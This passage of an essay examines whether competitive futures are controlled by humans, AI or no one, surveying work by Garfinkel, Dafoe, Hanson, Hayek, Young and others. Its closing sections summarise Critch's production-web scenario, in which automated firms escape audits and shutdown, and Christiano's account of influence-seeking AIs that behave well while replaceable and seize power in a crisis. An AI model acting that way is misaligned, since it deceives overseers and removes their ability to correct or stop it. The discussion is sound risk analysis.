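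Some futures do fall outside both human and AI control, but because of ignorance rather than competition. Assadi notes that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about the distant effects of present actions, and he sets this requirement aside to concentrate on coordination. A world government that had ended all unwanted competition might still have no idea what its laws would lead to in a thousand years, in which case its future would be out of control too.

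## The case that nobody has ever controlled the long-run future

No generation so far could foresee much of what followed it, so if ignorance alone can put a future out of control, no generation has controlled the long-run future. Most also had rivals. Some people who worry about AI have a quick extinction in mind, but increasingly they describe the danger as humanity "losing control of its future". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, uses this history to criticise that description. He argues that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its future, so it is unclear what it would be losing.

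Garfinkel looks back ten thousand years. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that social ranks would harden. Nobody really chose the modern world either, or understood it while it was taking shape. He names two causes, competitive pressure and random *drift*, which is change that builds up without anything pushing it in a consistent direction. He argues that no generation can choose the future while either is strong. He allows that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a large and lasting influence.

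Assadi does not dispute this history, since the rise of farming is his own model of an evolutionary future. But if most of history went that way, such a future would continue the usual pattern, and it would be unusual for anybody, human or AI, to take control.

### Three clearer worries

Garfinkel suggests three things people might mean instead. The first is that even the most powerful humans may end up with unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The second is that future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating strongly and then making some of its choices permanent, and that it may miss this opportunity.

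Control over the long-run future, control over one's own life, and satisfaction are separate things. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge. Garfinkel remarks that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. They might also be quite satisfied. He notes that missing an opportunity to control the long-run future is bad only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

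All three could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed far more because of politics than engineering. Anyone who assumed that obedient AI would be nearly enough to give humanity control should therefore put more weight on coordination. Garfinkel objects to how the dangers are described, but he does not conclude that they are small.

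### The spread of farming

Farming can replace foraging without anybody preferring it or any generation facing a decision about it. Farmers got more food from a given area, so their numbers could grow faster, and even a tiny difference in growth would have been enough for them to outnumber foragers eventually. Suppose farmers start at 1% of a region's people and their numbers grow by just 0.1% a year more than the foragers' do. After fifty years they are 1.05% of the population, a change nobody would notice, and after about 4,600 years they are half.

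Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the evidence suggests farmers were no healthier than foragers. The health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and farming also gave rise to inequality and warfare. This is evidence against the idea that farming spread because it made life better.

Farmers' poor health is consistent with the view that competition spread farming, but also with farming spreading by choice. A family might plant grain to have more food next winter. If it gets the food and more of its children survive, its neighbours may copy it. Some generations later, the land could hold many more people, crowded together and eating no better than their ancestors did. Each family would have gained by choosing to farm, but the population's health would still have declined. We could not tell from the skeletons of unhealthy farmers alone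 whether this happened or whether farmers drove unwilling foragers off the land.

"Nobody chose it" therefore combines claims of unequal strength. Almost certainly, nobody foresaw that farming would lead to kings and tax collectors, since the first states arose thousands of years after the first farms. It is less certain that foragers would have refused if they had known. They left no record of their opinions, and their answer might depend on whether they were shown an ancient slave market or a modern hospital. It is also uncertain how much farming spread through competition rather than willing imitation, and the balance probably varied from place to place. Farming is a strong example of people lacking control over the long run, but a somewhat weaker example of competition being the cause.

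Garfinkel adds that people's values largely changed after their technology and economies did. People did not first become fond of hierarchy and slavery and then build societies to match. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much. Nobody can measure this, but if it is even roughly right, a generation that wanted to set its descendants' values would have needed to control their technology as well.

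### When competition leaves no choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe tries to explain how people can make every decision about a technology and still have little control over where technology leads. Earlier writers, such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, had described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later historians and sociologists, known as constructivists, studied particular inventions and found no such force, only people with competing ideas, many dead ends, and designs, such as the bicycle's, that could have turned out differently.

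Dafoe thinks both groups noticed something real, but at different scales. He compares them to scientists studying water. Those who watch a pond learn that wind and thrown stones make ripples, while those who compare coasts around the world notice that the water rises and falls with the moon. The second finding is correct, though it may seem like superstition to the pond-watchers, especially if nobody can yet explain how the moon moves the water.

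Dafoe argues that military and economic competition shapes which ways of living last and spread. Any group can try a new way of living, but to keep it going, and especially to spread it, the group needs resources, and sooner or later it meets rivals who want the same ones. A well-known argument against determinism held that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

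The theory applies only when a practice affects wealth or military strength, rivals are close enough to exploit the difference, and they have had enough time to do so. Until then, a society can organize itself as it prefers. Britain, for instance, long kept a patchwork of local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its preference for local self-government. It did so until the costs became too high, which Dafoe dates to the First World War, and later built a national grid.

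Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Samurai stayed at the top of society, and the surrounding sea kept stronger armies away. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded trade. He demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop firing, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry.

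Japan's opening is good evidence that a society can lose its freedom to ignore a technology, but weaker evidence that nobody was in control. Perry came to open Japan to trade and succeeded, so the Japanese lost control over one large question to a foreign government. To find something that nobody chose, we have to ask why America had steamships and Japan did not, which leads back to generations of industrial rivalry.

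Few cases are even this clear, because governments usually act before a threat like Perry's arrives. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and seeing which ones crash. A state that fears defeat can likewise reform in advance, so competition may shape its decisions through decades of peace. But a minister who copies a rival out of fear may make the same reforms as one who admires it, and Dafoe acknowledges that a historian could equally attribute the reforms to an ideology of capitalism or national greatness.

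*Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of many countries over two hundred years, found that states adopt new technology faster when international power is less concentrated. It also linked government policies that promote technology to worries about growing competition. These findings support the first half of Dafoe's theory, that rivalry speeds adoption. They also suggest that the pressure varies, and that countries have more time to choose when a few powers dominate. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Dafoe, Garfinkel and Morgan MacInnes took up the question of whether rival states' institutions also become more alike.

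### Hanson on selection and drift

The economist Robin Hanson goes further than either of them. He expects selection to change what our descendants want in a predictable direction. *On Evolved Values* explains that evolution has so far given people a jumble of habits and desires that tended to produce descendants in the conditions of the time. A creature that knew it simply wanted more descendants could work out how to get them in conditions its ancestors never met. Hanson therefore argues that with enough further selection, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply want more descendants and know that they do.

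He does not think better government would change this. If a democratic world state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people good at influencing the state, and under an autocrat it would favour those who won the autocrat's approval. Doing good does not protect the values behind it either. A person who builds a useful bridge helps everyone, but if bridge-builders leave fewer descendants and imitators as a result, there will be fewer of them later.

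Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He expects such a society to decay slowly, and he doesn't think stopping or slowing evolution is worth that. In a later addition, he concedes that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in one of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though it could be hard to keep the world in that outcome. His prediction depends on selection being strong enough for long enough, which he assumes at the start.

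More recently he has worried about the opposite problem, which he calls *cultural drift*. Cultures keep changing, but selection no longer weeds out harmful changes. In the subtitle of one long interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, cultural evolution is humanity's superpower, "and we broke it". In the past, many separate cultures struggled to survive, and those with harmful customs shrank or vanished. Today there are fewer separate cultures, and they are rich and mostly at peace, so harmful customs can last a long time.

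Hanson's two worries are compatible because drift and selection accumulate at different rates. Suppose a culture takes one step in a random direction every generation. The steps partly cancel out, so after 100 generations it is typically about 10 steps from where it started, the square root of 100. Now suppose selection also pushes it a fifth of a step each generation, always in the same direction. Over 100 generations, that push moves it 20 steps. Drift matters more for the first 25 generations, after which selection overtakes it. If the push were ten times weaker, drift would matter more for 2,500 generations.

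A world government that ended all rivalry could still leave its citizens drifting, so less competition would not automatically mean more control. Garfinkel's argument covers this case, since he mentions drift alongside competition.

*The End Of Culture* sets aside two ways of restarting the old process of accidental variation and selection, a collapse back to the harsh conditions of earlier centuries and a division of the world into many isolated societies. Hanson now finds it most promising to replace that process with deliberate steering, though he thinks this would require three large and difficult achievements. In *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson (2026) warns that unless people find a way to adapt without mass death and fragmentation, civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely. But he is not very hopeful about collective choice, and has written that most possible solutions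 to drift would give humanity little conscious control over its future. One reader replied to *The End Of Culture* that a company can decide who belongs to it and what to reward, but a modern society cannot easily decide who is steering, or whether it should have a shared culture at all.

### Is AI a special case?

Hanson applies the same reasoning to the fear that AI systems will not share our values. In his view, our descendants were never going to share them either. He assumes that human beings can adopt almost any culture, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that economic and technological change will become more than fifty times faster within a century. At fifty times today's growth rate, the world economy would double about every four months instead of every fifteen years. If culture kept up, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as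 a thousand years at the present rate, and people would live to meet successors whose values they found alien.

The first assumption is open to dispute. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson defended it. Hanson says an ancient visitor would be upset by things such as our neglect of their gods, lack of respect for elders and casual attitude to family duty. Zvi Mowshowitz answers that many old practices were means to an end. People worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, he says, and might happily stop if they learned that it did no good. Hanson replies that most people do not regard their attitudes to marriage, nation or death as means to anything.

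Garfinkel sees a difference that Hanson plays down. Human biology strongly favours certain values, while AI systems need not share those tendencies. AI could therefore turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by the standards of foragers. But Garfinkel separates how bad the outcome is from how much freedom we have to choose it. Foragers may have had no more choice about farming than we have about AI. If so, a bad outcome would give us a much stronger reason to regret our lack of control, but it wouldn't mean that we had less control than foragers did.

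### Losing a chance

One reply to Garfinkel is that it still makes sense to speak of loss. Even if humanity has never controlled its future, it may have the potential to do so, and misaligned AI could destroy that potential. Similarly, a child who dies loses the chance to become a doctor without ever having been one. This reply is close to Garfinkel's own third worry.

A stronger version adds that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so people's first and last chance to influence who or what is in charge is while they are building it. Because this version claims more, it is less likely to be true. Its supporters answer that it might still deserve most of the effort, because so much would depend on our actions if it were true. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it is not evidence that control is achievable.

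In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that the ancients would, on reflection, be as horrified by us as Hanson supposes, but he grants the claim for the sake of argument. He then supposes that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants seemed to us like *paperclippers*, imaginary agents that want only to fill the universe with paperclips. In that case, he argues, anyone who cares whether the future is worth having would have a reason to steer it more, not less.

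Hanson's side can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after full reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

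Steering the future also doesn't have to involve brainwashing anybody. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to maximize paperclips. Somebody who diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, hasn't tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and thinks others should too.

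This reply succeeds against the suggestion that we should let values keep changing because they always have, but it doesn't address the historical claim. Steering may be desirable but beyond anyone's power, and in Lantz's paraphrase Hanson doubts that it is either fair or feasible. He compares it to people in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers would be like.

Yet Hanson also fears that humanity will succeed in blocking change. His example is nuclear energy, which he thinks could have given us ten times as much power if societies had not turned against it. That looks like at least a limited kind of control, because people kept a major technology out of much of the world of 2026 even though they could not have designed that world.

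### Choices that lasted

Other examples count against the word "never". In 1787 the delegates who wrote the United States Constitution gave every state two senators and forbade taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. Every state still has two senators. Many delegates wanted representation by population, and if they had prevailed, the Senate would be a different body today. That meets the definition of control as well as anything in politics does, but only for the rule itself. The delegates were not choosing a Senate in which California, with more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, has the same vote.

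Religions have lasted longer still. Most of Europe has been Christian, and most of the Middle East Muslim, for more than a thousand years. Vegetarianism is far more common in India than in southern China, even though the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepts that such cases are important but thinks technology and economics have mattered more over very long periods. These religious cases are also better evidence of influence than of control, since a founder with billions of followers may not have wanted most of what they do.

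Deliberate choice may be much older than any of this. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that majority coalitions ran early human bands and deliberately shaped their moral rules for the common good. They imposed the rules by force and punished people who broke them. Over hundreds of thousands of years, this punishment could have favoured the evolution of a conscience. Here people's aims shaped selection, whereas on Dafoe's account competition limits what people can aim at and keep.

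If this is right, humans chose some of the selection pressures that shaped them. But the evidence about such distant societies is indirect, and a band that punished a bully wanted a quieter life, not to give its distant descendants a conscience. It controlled its own rules but only influenced how the species evolved. Cofnas also thinks the balance of power between factions largely determines which rules prevail, so even the rules may have been compromises that no faction wanted.

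### Can the usual condition be a category?

A future that nobody controls can be a distinct kind of outcome even if nobody has ever controlled the long-run future, provided that lasting control is possible. Illiteracy, for example, is a useful category even though almost nobody could read for most of history, because people can learn to read. *The Choice Transition* describes one way lasting control might begin, with deliberate steering that shapes which new forces emerge. If lasting control is impossible, every future belongs in the category, so it can't be used to distinguish one future from another.

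We cannot settle from history which of these is true. The people who failed to control the long-run future had no worldwide communications and very little idea of what was coming. Their failure shows that control is hard to get without worldwide communications and foresight, and gives some reason to doubt that having both would make it easy.

The past also differs from the permanent equilibrium that Assadi thinks competition might one day reach. Foragers in 10,000 BC had no control over the long-run future, but somebody later might have gained some, whereas nobody could gain any once that equilibrium was reached.

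## The case that many agents control a competitive future between them

Someone would still decide each step towards such an equilibrium, as when a firm cuts its prices, a family plants grain or a minister copies a rival's army. One could therefore argue that the participants have *diffuse control* over the outcome, meaning that they control it together even though none of them could control it alone.

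If the argument succeeds, the third category disappears. A competitive future would be under human control if the competitors were human, under AI control if they were AI systems, and under shared control if both took part. But the argument must show that what happens depends on what the participants want to happen, not just that they have influence, which nobody denies.

### Prices and buyers

Markets are the best place to look for diffuse control because they often give people what they want with nobody in charge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained this by pointing out that the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Much of this knowledge is out of date within days, and a central office could not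 collect it as statistics without losing the details that matter. Hayek therefore thought the dispute over economic planning was about who should do it. The choice was between one authority planning for everyone and competition, which he defined as "decentralized planning by many separate persons".

His main example is tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and people all over the world use less of it, most of them without ever learning why. Suppose solder makers use 50 tonnes a month and would pay up to $40 a kilo, canners use 30 tonnes and would pay up to $30, and toymakers use 20 tonnes and would pay up to $15. A mine closes, and the supply falls from 100 tonnes to 80. The price rises above $15, the toymakers switch to plastic, and the others have all the tin they need. Nobody has had to decide whether toys matter more than canned soup. But if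 parents had wanted tin toys badly enough for the toymakers to bid $35, the canners would have lost those 20 tonnes instead.

This looks a lot like control by many people. If they had wanted different things, the tin would have gone elsewhere, and no official had to find out what they wanted.

In a popular version of the argument, buyers are the main influence on what companies produce. People reveal their preferences when they choose one product over another, as an essay published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, points out, and companies then make more of what sells. Economists call this *consumer sovereignty*. It is very unequal, since a household that spends ten times as much has ten times the effect, and one with no money has none. That is partly why Kulveit's group worries about a future in which people no longer earn wages.

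Buyers also decide less than the slogan suggests. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that when consumers value goods, they also value the means of producing them. Hayek called this "simply untrue". The value of tin depends on how much of it there is and what else people could do with it. Someone buying a can of soup knows neither, and helps determine where the tin goes without having any view on it.

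Buyers have a lot of control over which of the available products companies make, but much less over results that depend on what everybody else buys. A customer of the thousand fish farms who wants a clean lake can pay extra for fish from a farm that runs its filter, but the other 999 farms would still pollute the lake.

Hayek did not regard the market as a way of controlling the economy. He thought the problem was how to "dispense with the need of conscious control", and he described the price system as something people had stumbled upon without understanding it. A defender of diffuse control can answer that he was only rejecting control by a single mind. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but it doesn't show that the solder makers, canners and toymakers together controlled how the world's tin was used, since each planned only for their own business.

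### Invisible hands

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term *invisible-hand explanation*, after Adam Smith's phrase, for an account that explains a pattern by the choices of people who were not trying to produce it. A footpath across a field is a simple case. The first walker takes whatever route looks easiest and flattens some grass, which makes that route slightly easier for the next walker. After a few hundred people there is a path. Each walker only wanted to get to the other side, though the path may look as if somebody laid it out.

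Explanations of this kind support the idea of diffuse control in one respect. The walkers' actions fully explain the path, without any separate path-making force, and the walkers could have made a different path by walking somewhere else.

But an invisible-hand explanation also fits the ten firms that all skip safety tests, a result that none of them aimed at or wanted. Such an explanation shows that the participants produced the pattern, without showing whether they could have produced another one by wanting it.

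### People who set up the competition

Arora-Jonsson, Brunsson and Hasse (2020) argue in *Where Does Competition Come From?* that much competition is designed, as a football league is. They say people construct competition from four necessary elements: actors able to compete, a relationship in which they take account of each other, something they desire, and a belief that it is scarce.

Sociologists already distinguished competitors from the third party who chooses between them, such as a customer or a voter. Arora-Jonsson and his co-authors add a *fourth party*, who organises the contest. A government that wants schools to compete has to give each school its own management and budget, attach money to each pupil, and persuade parents that they are now customers. The attempt can fail, for example because some teachers refuse to compete when they think competing turns their students into commodities.

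Even competition that now seems natural may have needed this sort of work. The historian E. P. Thompson described how farm workers in Britain once measured work by the task, such as ploughing a field. People could treat an hour of labour as scarce, and so compete to buy and sell it, only after employers and others had spread the use of clocks and watches. According to The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Charles Lindblom made the more general claim in *Politics and Markets* that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

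If identifiable people set up a competition, it is reasonable to ask them to answer for the results. Arora-Jonsson and colleagues note that a government may take credit for rescuing an economy through budget discipline. Why should it not also take the blame if schools become more segregated after it makes them compete? In a later chapter, Arora-Jonsson, Brunsson and Hasse (2021), in *A new understanding of competition*, add that societies have often tried to tame competition or do away with it. They suggest that the guilds of medieval Europe and the Indian caste system may have been attempts of this kind. (The caste system is a reminder that less competition need not mean more freedom.)

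This is probably the best argument for diffuse control, because it replaces a vague "everyone" with ministries, regulators and judges who can change a rule on purpose. It applies very well to the ten firms, since a regulator could fine them.

This case has limits, and Arora-Jonsson and colleagues describe several. People can create competition by accident. Some compilers of university rankings say they only wanted to inform students, but a ranking has only one first place, and universities began to compete for it. Producers can also create desires through marketing, which has led people to want particular brands of trainers and water imported from Switzerland. The buyers who are supposed to steer producers may therefore want what producers have taught them to want.

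Ending a competition may be harder than starting one. In principle, removing one of the four elements is enough. But in experiments, researchers found it easier to get people into a competitive frame of mind than to get them out of it. Arora-Jonsson and his co-authors think that once a society takes a form of competition for granted, nobody can undo this simply by deciding to, although decisions can still weaken the competition. For instance, a government can reduce competition for jobs by creating more of them.

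Their theory does not cover some of the most important rivalries. They use "conflict", not "competition", when two nations want territory that one already holds, and there is no government above the nations to organise or stop such a conflict. Selection can also occur without their four elements, since Lewontin's bacteria undergo selection but have no desires.

### Responsibility without control

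Even if no regulator is willing or able to act, the participants may still be morally responsible for what they produce together, and it would be odd to hold people responsible for something entirely beyond their control. The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of this sort of responsibility in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), using the example of sweatshop clothing.

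The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer, which dealt with a Filipino exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many smaller factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. The company had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. At the bottom of such chains, employees often worked 10 to 16 hours a day for less than the legal minimum wage. A factory owner could reasonably say that he was barely solvent and would lose orders if he raised wages. Some poor governments could reasonably say that they would lose investment to other poor countries if they enforced their labour laws.

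Young considers a manager who hires thugs to beat workers guilty of a crime. But punishing him leaves the industry as it was, and when one factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. She therefore adds a second kind of responsibility, which does not depend on guilt. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure, including the shopper, shares a responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and Young holds that people can fulfill it only through collective action.

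Her figures suggest that buyers acting together could raise wages a lot for a small increase in price. Factory wages were often less than 6% of what the customer paid. At that rate, doubling the wages for a $20 shirt would add less than $1.20 to its price, provided nobody else in the supply chain took a larger cut. A single shopper who offers the shop an extra $1.20 cannot get it to the person who sewed the shirt, but a large buyer can do more. In 2003 the city council of Milwaukee voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

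Young says that participants in the industry are responsible only as part of the process that causes the injustice. They did not direct that process or intend its results. A defender of diffuse control could argue that participants already control the industry, because if they ought to change it, then presumably they can. But on Young's account they could acquire control by organising, which implies they do not have it yet.

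Some philosophers doubt that there is always somebody to hold responsible. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) defines a *responsibility void* as an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. On this account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct helped to cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

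In their simplest example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to guess between a station and a café, and they guess differently. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

Committees provide a more troubling example. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and vote on each condition separately. One thinks it is unsafe, another thinks it is illegal, and the third thinks it will lose money. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company builds the factory, although all three directors believe it should not. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that no individual is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick, and they later pointed out that a director could have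 voted tactically, by voting "no" on a condition they believed was met.

By Braham and van Hees's three conditions, the ten firms do not create a responsibility void. Each firm knows what it is doing, contributes to the accidents, and could run its tests. Testing would leave it at −9 instead of −7, but that loss is hardly an excuse. The verdict could change if testing meant bankruptcy. Braham and van Hees say that a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that he could have stopped only by seriously risking his life. If ruin similarly excuses a firm, harsher competition leaves fewer people to hold responsible.

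Braham and van Hees also consider procedures in which several people's choices produce a result that no one person can dictate. They prove that any such procedure must, in at least some cases, either leave a void or split responsibility, so that different people answer for different features of the result. They would rather accept the split. They had earlier argued that voids are unlikely in committees, but they find that argument much less convincing for the decentralised interactions that make up most of social life.

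Even where there is no responsibility void, responsibility is a poor guide to control. In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes than he did in each. Braham and van Hees conclude that Nader's supporters in those states share responsibility for Bush's presidency, because voting for Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Yet most of them were politically very far from Bush, so they were responsible for nearly the opposite of what they wanted. Young may well be right about what shoppers owe the people who make their clothes, but this would not show that shoppers control the clothing industry.

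### When good results come from failure

The case for diffuse control is appealing largely because markets often work well, which seems to reflect many sensible decisions. But the economist Armen Alchian showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that shops can be full of things people want without such decisions having put them there.

Alchian imagines thousands of drivers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might praise their drivers for planning ahead. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the cars stranded there start up again, and traffic is again on the road with petrol, though no driver has changed course.

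He applies this to wages. Suppose half the firms in an industry employ ten workers per machine and the other half employ five. Wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells an interviewer that the firm has not changed its methods. If the firms with ten workers per machine then go bankrupt, the industry average falls from seven and a half workers per machine to five, so the industry has adapted to higher wages even though no firm decided to adapt.

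A long record of success is not good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have been ahead the whole time by luck alone. To judge whether a firm has lasted a century because of good management, we would need to know how many firms started at the same time.

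Alchian began with pure chance to show how much it could explain, not to claim that business people really behave this way. He then added foresight, imitation of successful rivals, and trial and error. Economists have drawn opposite lessons from his argument. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, evolutionary economists admire it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists treat it as a powerful defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits.

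Defenders of diffuse control can reasonably reply that people set the conditions under which firms survive. In a real market, customers decide which firms make a profit, and legislators decide which costs a firm has to pay. Even if firms act at random, these people determine which of them last. This reply rescues the argument when those people know what they are selecting for, as a city does when it buys only from manufacturers with decent labour standards. Most shoppers do not know, and a shopper who picks the cheaper of two shirts may be helping to select for factories with blocked fire exits.

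### The market as a prison

Lindblom thought that markets make it much harder than it looks for voters to change the conditions for survival through their governments. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), he argued that many market reforms bring an automatic punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. The philosopher Colin Farrelly, in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), asks why no serious party proposes to double the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like it, but the party would expect companies to dismiss workers and move their money abroad.

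Nobody has to organise or even intend this punishment. A government can forbid many things, but it can't order people to invest or hire. It has to induce them, and each company decides for itself whether the inducement is still good enough. Business leaders aren't in control either, because they have to follow the inducements too. An owner who kept an unprofitable factory open out of public spirit could do so only until the money ran out.

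Lindblom's argument is a problem for the idea of diffuse control because the same people may vote for a reform as citizens and then, as shoppers and savers, take their money away from the companies whose prices it has raised or whose profits it has cut. They make both sets of choices freely, and together those choices may defeat what most of them wanted.

On Farrelly's account, however, Lindblom held that markets repress change without completely stopping it. Many countries have minimum wages and pollution laws, and Farrelly thinks a just society would push a reform through when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment. If all countries adopted the same rule, companies could not avoid it by moving, which would remove part of the punishment, but they could still invest less. A shared rule would require coordination between states, which is one of Assadi's three ways out, and the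 states would have to coordinate while competing for the same investment.

### Causing and steering

If the ten firms voted on a binding rule about safety tests, they would choose testing. Yet the same firms, with the same preferences, all skip the tests when they decide separately. Together they cause the whole result in both cases, but it follows from what they want for the industry only when they vote. Adding up everyone's influence is therefore not enough to establish whether anyone has control, even diffuse control.

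A defender can answer that the firms could have arranged the vote, and that a group still has a power when it fails to use it. This is convincing for the fishers of Alanya, who made such an agreement work. It is less convincing for the fish farmers, who could not make Mike join their agreement and would each rather somebody else paid to enforce it.

The firms, the fishers and the farmers at least live at the same time and know what they are trying to agree about. A purchase today helps decide what the shops will stock next month, and a vote may decide the law for a decade. Neither does much to decide what the world will be like in two hundred years. Its laws and products will depend on people who cannot buy or vote yet, and competition may have changed what people want by then.

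## The case that competition ends with someone in control

Competition might end before it has spent two hundred years changing what people want. One competitor could win outright, or the competitors could reach an agreement that holds, and somebody could then decide what happens next. Some researchers go further and describe the best-known stories about runaway competition as AI takeovers. If they are right, someone is in charge in those futures, and the third category isn't needed to describe them.

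### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells one of these stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers run a company. The software can do most of their work, so managers let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries start trading mainly with one another. Critch calls this group the *production web*. Robotic factories soon allow it to operate without outside input, and within a few years its members have replaced almost all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

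At first people have little to complain about, because the companies sell goods very cheaply. The low prices also make it hard to bring a case under competition laws based on harm to consumers. The companies stop using banks because payments managed by humans are too slow for them, so governments lose the records they would need for an audit. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether they are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

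Critch then changes who does what in the story, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

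He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step, and even if somebody interferes with one participant. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

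Critch says we could explain the extinction by the behaviour of many agents, none of them mainly responsible, or by a competitive pressure that gradually excluded people. He considers the two explanations compatible, much as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He thinks we probably need both remedies.

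The three versions explain the idea better than they show that it is true. Critch wrote them all to end the same way, and a real economy might react differently if engineers lost their jobs before managers did. A fourth, much faster version also ends in extinction, but it has something closer to rulers. Automated organisations cover the planet with factories that build more factories, and three of the organisations agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid a conflict.

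### Getting what we can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower decline in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best when people can measure success quickly. A campaign can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use that method to help him work out whether Alice would make society more like the one he wants. Police can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes they have prevented. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

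For a while, people notice these problems and fix them. Later the fixes become too complicated for humans to design, so people need AI to design them, and this AI also pursues something measurable. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors try to do good with their wealth, but their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano expects disagreement about whether things are going badly, because people get richer for a while. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that they have lost control. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he similarly describes a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

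The second part of the essay explains how such a world could end up under AI control. Training tests a huge number of possible AI behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that seeks influence for its own purposes would also score well, since a good score is a way to get influence. It would keep behaving well as long as people could replace it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might make many automated systems fail at once. Influence-seeking AIs would then stop cooperating, because they would gain more by holding on to power in the aftermath. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

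If this is right, the decline described in the first part could be a stage on the way to AI control. But Christiano expects many powerful systems to remain after the crisis. Unless they share a goal or reach an agreement, they could keep competing with one another after people have lost all influence.

### What counts as a takeover

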